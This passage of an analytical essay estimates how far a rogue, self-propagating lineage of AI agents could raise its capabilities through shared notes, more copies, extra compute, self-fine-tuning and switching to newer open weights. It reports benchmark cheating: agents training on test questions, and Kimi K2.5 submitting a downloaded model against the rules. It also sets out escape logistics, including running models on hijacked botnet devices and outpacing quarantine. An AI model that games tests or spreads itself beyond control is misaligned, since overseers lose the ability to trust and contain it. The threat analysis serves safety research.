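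Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the theory behind this in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which treats culture as a second system of inheritance with its own variation and selection. Other apes also have local traditions, so the theory has to explain why theirs accumulate so few improvements. Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed an answer in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* (2009). A chimpanzee that watches another use a tool mostly learns what the tool achieves and then works out its own way to do it, so chimpanzee traditions stay within what one animal could invent alone. People copy the actions and teach each other, so an improvement survives long enough for somebody to build on it.

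Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes cases in which intelligent people did badly without this inheritance. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills weakened and died in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a plant the local people knew how to prepare safely. Their brains were as good as anybody's, but they lacked a recipe that no individual was likely to invent in the time available.

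In 2004 Henrich had published a model that connects the growth of skill to the number of learners. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary with a spread β, and with enough learners somebody will do better than the original by luck or experiment. The average skill z then changes in each generation by

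Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With α = 5 and β = 1, a group of 20 loses about 1.4 units of skill per generation. A group of more than about 83 gains skill, and a group of 1,000 gains about 2.5 units per generation. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania had apparently lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, but archaeologists have disputed this explanation.

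In this model skill can rise forever, because copying costs the same however complicated the skill has become. Suppose instead that the loss grows with skill, so that α = cz. Skill then levels off at

z = β(0.577 + ln N) / c

Ten times as many learners would raise this limit by only 2.3β/c, while halving c would double it. For a lineage of AI agents, c would depend heavily on the weights, because they affect how well agents write notes and understand the ones they receive. So under this assumption, there is a limit to what a lineage can accumulate, and running more copies raises it very slowly.

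A more basic reply is that weights are better compared with a person's synapses than with the genome. People learn by changing their synapses, so a medical student in training resembles an agent that fine-tunes itself, even though her genome stays the same. A fixed-weight agent is more like a doctor who can't form new memories and has to reread the textbook before each patient. The agent reads very fast, but it can only take in a limited amount at once.

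This becomes a problem when the notes grow. Anthropic gave a model about 350,000 internal documents from a software company, or about 420 million tokens. A model that could read a million tokens at a time would need 420 readings to get through them. Over 128 sessions, the model condensed the documents into a set of linked pages. Portfolio reports that using these pages raised its score on a 25-question test from 13% to 48%, so it still got about half the questions wrong. A person who had worked at the company for ten years would presumably have done much of this reading once and remembered the important parts.

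However, a lot of human culture is also stored outside people's heads. People can use a calculator without knowing how it works, and an agent can run an inherited program without understanding or even reading it. This may be why stored programs helped in the puzzle experiment when general advice did not. How far the human comparison holds probably depends on how much useful knowledge agents can turn into programs. Programs would work well for testing software but not for judging whether a stranger is lying.

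Unlike early humans, the first member of a rogue lineage would start with the results of thousands of years of culture, because a language model has already learned from a large part of what people have written. To make similar progress, the lineage would have to discover things that are not in its training data, which is a lot slower than learning what others already know. Human culture is therefore good evidence that the ceiling V*(W) may lie far above what a first agent achieves, but weaker evidence that a lineage would get there soon.

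Experiments on culture among language models are recent, and none has followed a population for long enough to settle this. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents lived in a simulated world where they could leave lasting objects, such as texts, for others to find. The paper reports that culture accumulated only when agents repeatedly reused and extended earlier objects, and that producing many objects was not enough. When agents could communicate only by messages, the chains of ideas that built on earlier ones stayed short and broken.

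*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to the test that Tennie, Call and Tomasello suggest, which is whether a learner can acquire something it could not have invented. Groups of strong models developed new languages while working together. Weaker models could not develop such a language on their own, but they could learn some of the strong models' languages. This is real cultural transmission, but the languages came from models with better weights. A lineage whose members all run the same weak model would have no stronger model to learn such languages from.

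### More copies

A lineage of a thousand agents can give all of them the same task and keep the best answer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that this reaches the ceiling of the best agent in the group and no more. If Cᵢ is the scaffold of agent i and all k agents share the weights W, then

V*(best of k) = max[V*(W, C₁), …, V*(W, Cₖ)]

If one agent can reach a quality of at most 0.7 and another at most 0.8, choosing between their answers gives at most 0.8, because the chosen answer always comes from one of them. The researchers originally conjectured that a group could do better than its best member, since its members together can reach more answers than any one of them can. Lean, the program that checked their proofs, found a counterexample in which two agents reach different answers of equal quality, so the pair has more answers to choose from but no better ones.

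The result applies only to one task at a time and to a choice between finished answers, so it leaves room for groups to do better than their best member. If one agent can fix only the database bugs in a program and another only the display bugs, together they can fix both. When one agent continues from another's draft, as people in human institutions mostly do, the group is a single system with a more elaborate scaffold, and its limit is V*(W) instead of the limit of its best member.

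Choosing the best answer requires some way to recognise it. Without one, the group can take a majority vote, which can be more accurate than any single voter. Suppose three agents each fail one of three tasks. If each fails a different task, two of the three are right on every task, so the majority is always right. If all three fail the same task, the majority fails it too. In general, the majority is right on every task exactly when fewer than half the agents fail each one.

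Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked this condition on the 55 software bugs from their revision experiment. They counted each combination of model, feedback and run as a separate agent, for a total of 30. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the bugs (42%), and every round included at least one bug that all 30 failed on. The average agent failed on 36%, so voting was no improvement, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

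This was about the least varied group possible, as the researchers acknowledge, and agents from different companies might do better. The researchers also counted every failure as a vote for the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ, the right one can win with well under half the votes. But the members of a fixed-weight lineage all run one model, so they would closely resemble this group and tend to share blind spots.

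Consulting the same group again and again, with more attention each time to the tasks it still gets wrong, also has a limit. Suppose that even the best weighted vote of the group's members fails a fraction ε of the tasks. Then the group cannot keep supplying members that are right on at least a share ½ + γ of the reweighted tasks for more than

T = ln(1/ε) / 2γ²

rounds. If one task in 55 defeats every combination and γ is 0.1, this gives about 200 rounds. After that, the lineage has to add something new to the group, because more computation spent on the old members will not provide it.

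### More computing power

A lineage can also let each agent work longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on simulated networks. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent could use, and it had not levelled off at the largest budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many tokens as the one before.

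Better weights made a larger difference in the same tests. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the larger network, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, nearly six times as many.

An agent can also use extra computation to attempt a task repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

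| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a benchmark that contains tasks of all these kinds, the share solved at least once can keep rising with the number of attempts. That rise reflects greater capability only if the agent can tell which attempts succeeded. If it has a test that recognises the one good repair among a hundred, it can do harder tasks with a larger budget. Without such a test, it can only pick a repair at random, and its chance of success is still 1%.

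On FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems on a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The larger number is the relevant one for someone who wants the solutions, since a correct proof is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it. But it is weak evidence of how the model would do on the next problem at the original budget.

A rogue lineage would need a source for this computing power, and Anthropic's study includes an estimate for the kind of devices that criminals already control in large numbers. The researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. The Kimwolf botnet had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, enough for about 133,000 such groups. Tom's Hardware reports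 that all these groups together would supply as much computing power for running models as roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number that METR's researchers disagreed about, 10,000 H100s, is 250 times as large.

Getting to two million devices would also be slow. Running at the speed of the television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take between 28 and 51 hours to set up a model on one new host. Tom's Hardware calculates that two million devices would need some 6,300 years of agents' work, but a growing population would divide that work among more and more agents. If the population doubled every five days, a single group of 15 boxes would become 131,000 groups in 17 doublings, or about twelve weeks. This assumes that nobody interferes. When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices carried Mirai, an earlier botnet, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, according to La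 Nouvelle Tribune. A population losing members at that rate would have to double about every 3.8 days to stay the same size.

The estimate could be much too low, since a real lineage could also use better hardware, and Zhou and Freeman point to data-centre chips as the obvious target. But the computing power of 40 H100s is much less useful spread over 133,000 groups of television boxes than in one room. The groups could make 133,000 separate attempts at a problem, each extremely slowly. At 0.39 tokens per second, one agent would take almost ten months to write ten million tokens of connected work, and adding more groups would shorten that only if the agents could divide the work.

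## Lineages that can fine-tune their weights

A lineage that can train its model can use computing power for more than running extra copies. Training replaces the weights W with new weights W′, which moves the ceiling from V*(W) to V*(W′), and the new ceiling may be higher or lower. Experiments so far suggest that a lineage could raise its ceiling, mainly on narrow tasks with automatic checks, but that a shortage of chips, data and reliable feedback would probably keep the rise fairly small.

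### What training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives examples of inputs with desired outputs, and training adjusts its weights to make those outputs more likely. The coding agent could train on its own successful repairs or on those of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts but no examples of good ones.

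A prompt can contain only lessons that somebody can put into words, and it takes up part of the limited text that a model can read at once. Training changes the model's computation, so the model may learn to recognise a certain kind of bug immediately, as an experienced programmer does without a checklist. According to Ren and colleagues, such changes are also more stable than changes to the scaffold.

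Training every weight of a large model is expensive. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to them. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 17 million entries. The adapter builds its correction to that table by multiplying two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have only about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% as many.

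Adapters would make it much easier for a lineage to pass on what it has learned through training. If the original weights are public, a parent can send its copy only the adapter. On a slow home connection, a terabyte of weights would take nine days to upload, while an adapter 1% of that size would take a little over two hours. The lineage can also remove an adapter that turns out badly and recover its old model, so it avoids the damage that ruined many of Hintze's weight-mutating populations.

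### Prompts against training on the same model

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two routes on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. GEPA is a method for evolving prompts. It runs a prompt on a few tasks, then a model reads the full record of each attempt, including any error messages, and writes a revised prompt. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one task, even if its average is lower, which helps it avoid getting stuck on an early success.

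For the other route, Agrawal and colleagues trained the weights with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, using 24,000 attempts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After prompt evolution | Attempts for prompt evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
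| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Prompt evolution gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning, and used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts. (The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the attempts before GEPA found its best prompt for IFBench.) Prompt evolution probably did better because a model that reads the whole record of a long attempt can often see which step went wrong, while reinforcement learning reduces the attempt to a single number.

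These results may understate the benefit of fine-tuning, because 24,000 attempts is fairly few for reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues mention recent projects that used up to hundreds of thousands. Their main comparison also trained adapters rather than all the weights, though training all the weights gave a similar result.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't tell us which route has the higher ceiling. The averages fill only three of the four cells that such a test would need:

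| | Original prompts | Evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| Trained weights | 48.9 | Missing from the comparison |

A score well above 54.9 in the empty cell would suggest that training added something prompts could not, while a score near 54.9 would suggest that training and prompt evolution produced much the same improvements. AIME is the only benchmark where training beat the evolved prompt, and its six-point lead there amounts to only about two of the 30 problems.

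Better prompts also left most of the gap between models. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts with Qwen3-8B and then gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. GPT-4.1 Mini led Qwen3-8B by 7.8 points when both models used the original prompts and by 7.2 points when both used the evolved ones.

Reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains in programming, where tests can score every attempt. In 2025, the Agentica project and the company Together AI created the agent DeepSWE by training the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks. The training raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, from about 23% to 42%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gained even more on similar tasks by rewriting only its scaffold. The models and test conditions differed, so the two gains can't be compared directly. Still, the scaffold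 result shows that a gain of about 20 points from training need not mean that the old weights had reached their limit.

Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. But Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training could produce solutions the original model had not found even in many attempts.

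This dispute matters less for a rogue lineage than it may seem, because training can make an agent more capable at any realistic budget either way. If training raises the agent's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in three, the agent needs far fewer attempts to solve it and has a reasonable chance of success when it gets only one.

### The worst case for one open-weight model

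The closest thing to a direct measurement of how much fine-tuning can increase the capability of public weights comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company released it in August 2025. They wanted to know what a skilled adversary could do with the weights. They assumed the adversary could spend a seven-figure sum on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers.

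Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer questions, which didn't make its answers any better. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

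In cybersecurity, where the model had not refused to begin with, training made little difference. Scores on professional-level contest problems rose by less than the measurement error. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points. The model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general agent skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more specialised training helped so little.

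This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning adds less when the developer has already done a lot of it. The developer has already made the easier gains, and the rest require better data or more computation than an outsider is likely to have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and that better scaffolds might have raised the scores further. OpenAI was also assessing its own product before release, although it used strong internal methods and made some of its tests with an outside partner.

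The absolute scores are out of date, since both gpt-oss and o3 are far behind the best models of late 2026. Comparing scores before and after training is still useful, but the comparison covers one model and two subjects. Wallace and colleagues did not test the model's ability to self-improve, partly because they thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to improve that ability much.

### Agents that train other models

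A rogue lineage would have to do its own training, without OpenAI's engineers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. An agent receives a raw model, which can continue text but has not learned to follow instructions, and has 10 hours on one H100 chip to improve the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agent has to find its own data and write its own training program. The test combines four small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks.

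In the original tests in March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which human teams had trained to follow instructions, scored 51.1%. But the raw models scored 18.1% without further training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Apart from BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, the agent's training did no better overall than these examples.

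Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that reached 39.0% with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its scores on the individual benchmarks show where the gap to human work remains:

| Benchmark | Raw model | Raw model with examples | Trained by TrainExplorer | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
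| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 29.2 |

The agent beat the human teams on function calling, which is narrow and easy to check. It did much worse than they did on creative writing and difficult mathematics. TrainExplorer also trained a separate model for each benchmark, while the official versions are general-purpose models.

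Some of the gain comes simply from teaching models to answer in the right format. GPQA has four answer choices, so random guessing would score 25%, but the raw models score 8.5% because they often format their answers incorrectly. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach roughly 30% on the whole benchmark just by teaching models to follow instructions and format answers correctly. This would be of little use to a lineage, which would presumably start with an official version. It would then have to improve on the 51.1%, which no agent in these comparisons has reached on average.

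The scaffold makes a large difference to how well an agent trains models. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding harness, and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer chooses methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so it can tell which change helped. A lineage could therefore improve its scaffold first, then use it to improve its weights.

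Fine-tuning can also make a model better at fine-tuning others. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected records of frontier models doing training tasks and used the best records to fine-tune two open-weight models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, about level with the much larger GLM-5.2 and slightly above GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. The number of combinations of model and benchmark in which it completed a training run also rose, from 15 to all 28.

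The scaffold, which included written advice on how to train models, was the same before and after fine-tuning. The new weights therefore improved performance beyond what this advice had achieved, although better advice might have narrowed the difference. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B learned from the same records but improved from 7.7% to only 16.5%. How much a model can gain from fine-tuning evidently depends on the weights it starts with.

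This result weakens the assumption that led OpenAI's researchers to leave self-improvement out of their study. Training on a few hundred good records more than doubled a medium-sized model's score on a central part of AI research. But those records came from frontier models, so the gain depended on outside help. Gao and colleagues also note that they did not use the improved model to train its successor. Their agents trained models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, while a lineage improving itself would have to train a model as large as the one doing the training.

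### Errors that training can make permanent

Even strong agents make basic mistakes when they train models. Gao and colleagues examined 100 training sessions by frontier models. In 23 of them, the trained model did not stop writing at the end of its answer, because the agent had mishandled the marker that ends an answer. In 22, the agent used far too little data. In another sample of 100 sessions, where the agents had extra written guidance, only 3 used too little data, but 14 still produced models that failed to stop properly. A lineage could pass on notes about such mistakes, but each one it discovers for itself uses up a training run.

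Errors in the training data are harder to notice. Suppose the coding agent attempts 1,000 repairs and trains on those that pass its tests. The tests accept every correct repair and one in ten of the wrong ones. If the agent gets 40% of the repairs right, 400 correct and 60 wrong repairs pass, so 13% of its training examples are wrong. On harder bugs, where it gets only 5% right, 50 correct and 95 wrong repairs pass, so about two thirds of the examples are wrong. Tests that work well on familiar tasks can therefore make training harmful on tasks the agent can barely do, where it most needs to improve.

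Gao and colleagues found that careful data selection matters a great deal. On a smaller version of PostTrainBench, their 35-billion-parameter model scored 30.7% when they removed only the records that showed bad working habits, 26.1% when they removed only those that had brought no improvement, and 53.3% when they removed both. Errors can also build up over generations. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output got steadily worse, though keeping some of the original human data reduced the damage.

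A model can also lose old skills while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so training the coding agent only on software bugs may make it worse at planning or writing persuasive messages. Engineers reduce this by mixing examples of other tasks into the training data. But a lineage that tests its descendants only on bugs might not detect the loss until a descendant failed at something the lineage needed to survive.

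Weak scoring is an old problem for programs that improve themselves. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules for solving problems. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Agents today still need supervision. On PostTrainBench, some agents train models on the test questions, which raises the score without making the model generally better. An automated judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, 12 times in 84 runs. The benchmark gives flagged runs the score the model had before the agent trained it, but a rogue lineage would probably have no such judge.

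### What forty chips could train

Two million hijacked television boxes would have about as much computing power for running models as 40 H100 chips, by the estimate from the Anthropic study. Suppose, very generously, that they could also train models as fast as 40 H100s. At full theoretical speed, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a month has about 2.6 million seconds, so in a month they could perform

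40 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1 × 10²³

operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. That is 5,000 times as many, so the boxes would need about 400 years. Ten thousand H100s, the number that METR's researchers disagreed about, would need about 20 months at full speed. Large training runs typically reach something like 40% of full speed, which would make it about four years.

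Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch. As a rule of thumb, training requires six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model of 30 billion weights on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than eight minutes on 40 H100s at full speed. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take more than two years on the same hardware.

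Reinforcement learning needs more computation than this because the model has to make many attempts, but it can still be affordable. DeepSWE's developers used 64 H100s for six days, and 40 H100s could do the same training in about ten. Rank and colleagues put the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so DeepSWE's training would cost about $25,000, and a 10-hour PostTrainBench run would cost at most about $30. OpenAI's researchers assumed a range that starts at $1 million of computing, which 40 H100s could do in about a year.

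All these times assume that the chips are in one place. Scattered devices would take much longer because machines that train a model together have to keep combining their results. In the simplest arrangement, each machine calculates a correction for every weight at each step, and the machines exchange these corrections before starting the next one. For a model of 9 billion weights, with two bytes per correction, each machine has to send about 18 gigabytes per step. This takes about a third of a second on a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but four hours on a home connection of 10 megabits per second. Over a thousand steps, communication alone would take about six minutes in the data centre and five and a half months on home connections.

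Some methods let each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything, and adapters reduce how much it has to send. With an adapter that has 1% as many numbers as the model, the thousand exchanges would take about 40 hours. But each machine still has to hold the model and the extra numbers that training requires. Full training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while a compressed model can run on about half a byte. At those rates, a model with 9 billion weights needs 4.5 gigabytes to run and 144 gigabytes to train, which is far more than any television box has.

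Reinforcement learning suits scattered devices better, because they can make their attempts separately and send only the results to a central machine that does the training. Each attempt would still be slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of 15 boxes would need about seven hours for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Training for 200 rounds would take about two months if each round had to wait for attempts by the latest model. Adding boxes would give more attempts per round but wouldn't shorten the rounds.

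So a lineage with a modest income would do better to rent a few chips than to hijack millions of devices. It could then afford many small fine-tunes, and perhaps a run like DeepSWE's, but it couldn't afford to train a frontier model from scratch. The provider could cut off its access to the chips.

### How far the ceiling moves

When companies fine-tune models, the gains have no obviously low limit. The official versions of the PostTrainBench models score more than 40 points higher than the raw ones, and some of the largest recent advances in AI have come from reinforcement learning on models that companies had already built. But these companies have many chips, carefully chosen data and people who can judge the results. A rogue lineage would be short of all of these, and its starting weights would already contain most of the gains their developer had found.

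A lineage might compensate by getting better at training itself. Suppose the first round of fine-tuning raises its ceiling by g, and each later round raises it by q times as much as the round before. If q is less than 1, the total rise is

g / (1 − q)

With g = 5 points, the ceiling would eventually rise by 10 points if q = 0.5 and by 50 points if q = 0.9. If q were 1 or more, the rise would have no limit in this model. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on q, but none of these experiments measured q, because none repeatedly used an improved model to train its successor.

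For a lineage with few chips, q is probably well below 1. The early rounds use up the best data and the easiest improvements, and in later rounds the agent has to learn from tasks it usually fails, where the training examples it generates contain the most errors. A strong automatic check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, could keep q higher in some fields. More skilled agents could also raise g and q, and the rise from 23% to 39% on PostTrainBench within one year suggests agents are gaining this skill quickly. Fine-tuning therefore seems likely to raise the ceiling by a limited amount rather than remove it, though the increase could be large in programming and mathematics and will probably grow.

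A lineage can also get better weights by downloading them instead of training. On PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly tried to train a raw Qwen model and got only unusable output. It then submitted the official version of the same model, which anyone can download. The benchmark's rules forbid this, but a rogue lineage would have no reason to follow them.

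## Lineages that can switch to stronger weights

In one PostTrainBench test, Kimi K2.5 failed to train a model and submitted a finished one instead. A lineage that switches weights would do this routinely, which would save it a huge amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. Forty H100 chips running at full theoretical speed would need more than four and a half years to perform that many. Downloading the weights takes a day or less on an ordinary office connection.

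Let O(t) be the set of weights that a lineage can obtain at time t, and R(t) the set that it can run on the hardware it has then. Its ceiling is

V*(t) = max V*(W), over all W in both O(t) and R(t)

Developers add to O(t) whenever they publish a model. They can't remove a copy the lineage has already saved, even if they delete the original. R(t) is less secure. A lineage that loses its servers may have to go back to a smaller model, so the ceiling can fall as well as rise.

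### How far open weights trail the best closed models

For most lineages, O(t) would consist of open-weight models, so the ceiling depends on how far these trail closed models, which companies keep on their own machines. Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This test is lenient, because the open model had to score higher in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. The lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

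Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks but matched only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, but that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

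More recent figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which applied a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months |
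| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

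The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Consistent with this, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 12 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 19 points lower on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI does not publish. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may arise because outside hosts run the open models badly. The leading closed-model companies also don't always release their best models, and public indexes don't include unreleased ones.

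Even so, open models have so far repeated quite large jumps in closed models' abilities. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest increases in cyber ability since it began testing. In July, it declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but was still far behind the leading American models. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's independent estimate of the lag is only a month or two longer.

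### The staircase

Suppose the closed frontier gains 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is close to its recent pace. A lag of four months is then worth

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

A lineage that always switches to the best open weights stays about 5 points below the frontier, while one that starts with the same weights and keeps them falls further behind each month.

| Time since the start | Switching lineage, points below the frontier | Frozen lineage, points below the frontier |
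|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 months | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 5 | 20 |
| 2 years | 5 | 35 |

After a year, the two lineages are 15 points apart. That is nearly twice the 8-point gap that Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI directly measured a gap of 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11, which is more than the 5 points implied by the four-month lag. Most of the discrepancy comes from the lenient test behind that lag. A stricter test gives a lag of six months, which implies 7.5 points. The difference between the lineages does not depend on which lag is right, since both start from open weights.

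In reality the switching lineage would climb in steps, because new weights arrive all at once. Epoch AI's data include these steps:

| Release | Open-weight model | Score | Points above DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 142.2 | 0 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 4.3 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 6.0 |
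| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 9.4 |

A lineage that had kept DeepSeek-R1 would have been 9.4 points behind after eleven months. At 15 points a year, the gap would have been about 14 points, although each score could be wrong by several points. The listed scores also rose very unevenly. They gained only 0.7 points between July and December, so a lineage that kept switching during those months would have had little advantage over one that stopped in July.

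Could a better scaffold make up the difference? The frozen lineage would need improvements worth 15 points in the first year and another 15 in the second, while gains from rewriting the scaffold tend to shrink. The switching lineage can also use most of the same improvements. As the Darwin Gödel Machine showed, a scaffold that evolved around one model can work even better with a newer one. If both lineages find scaffold improvements worth s points to the frozen one, and a share τ of that value carries over to the new weights, the gap after a year is

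15 − (1 − τ)s

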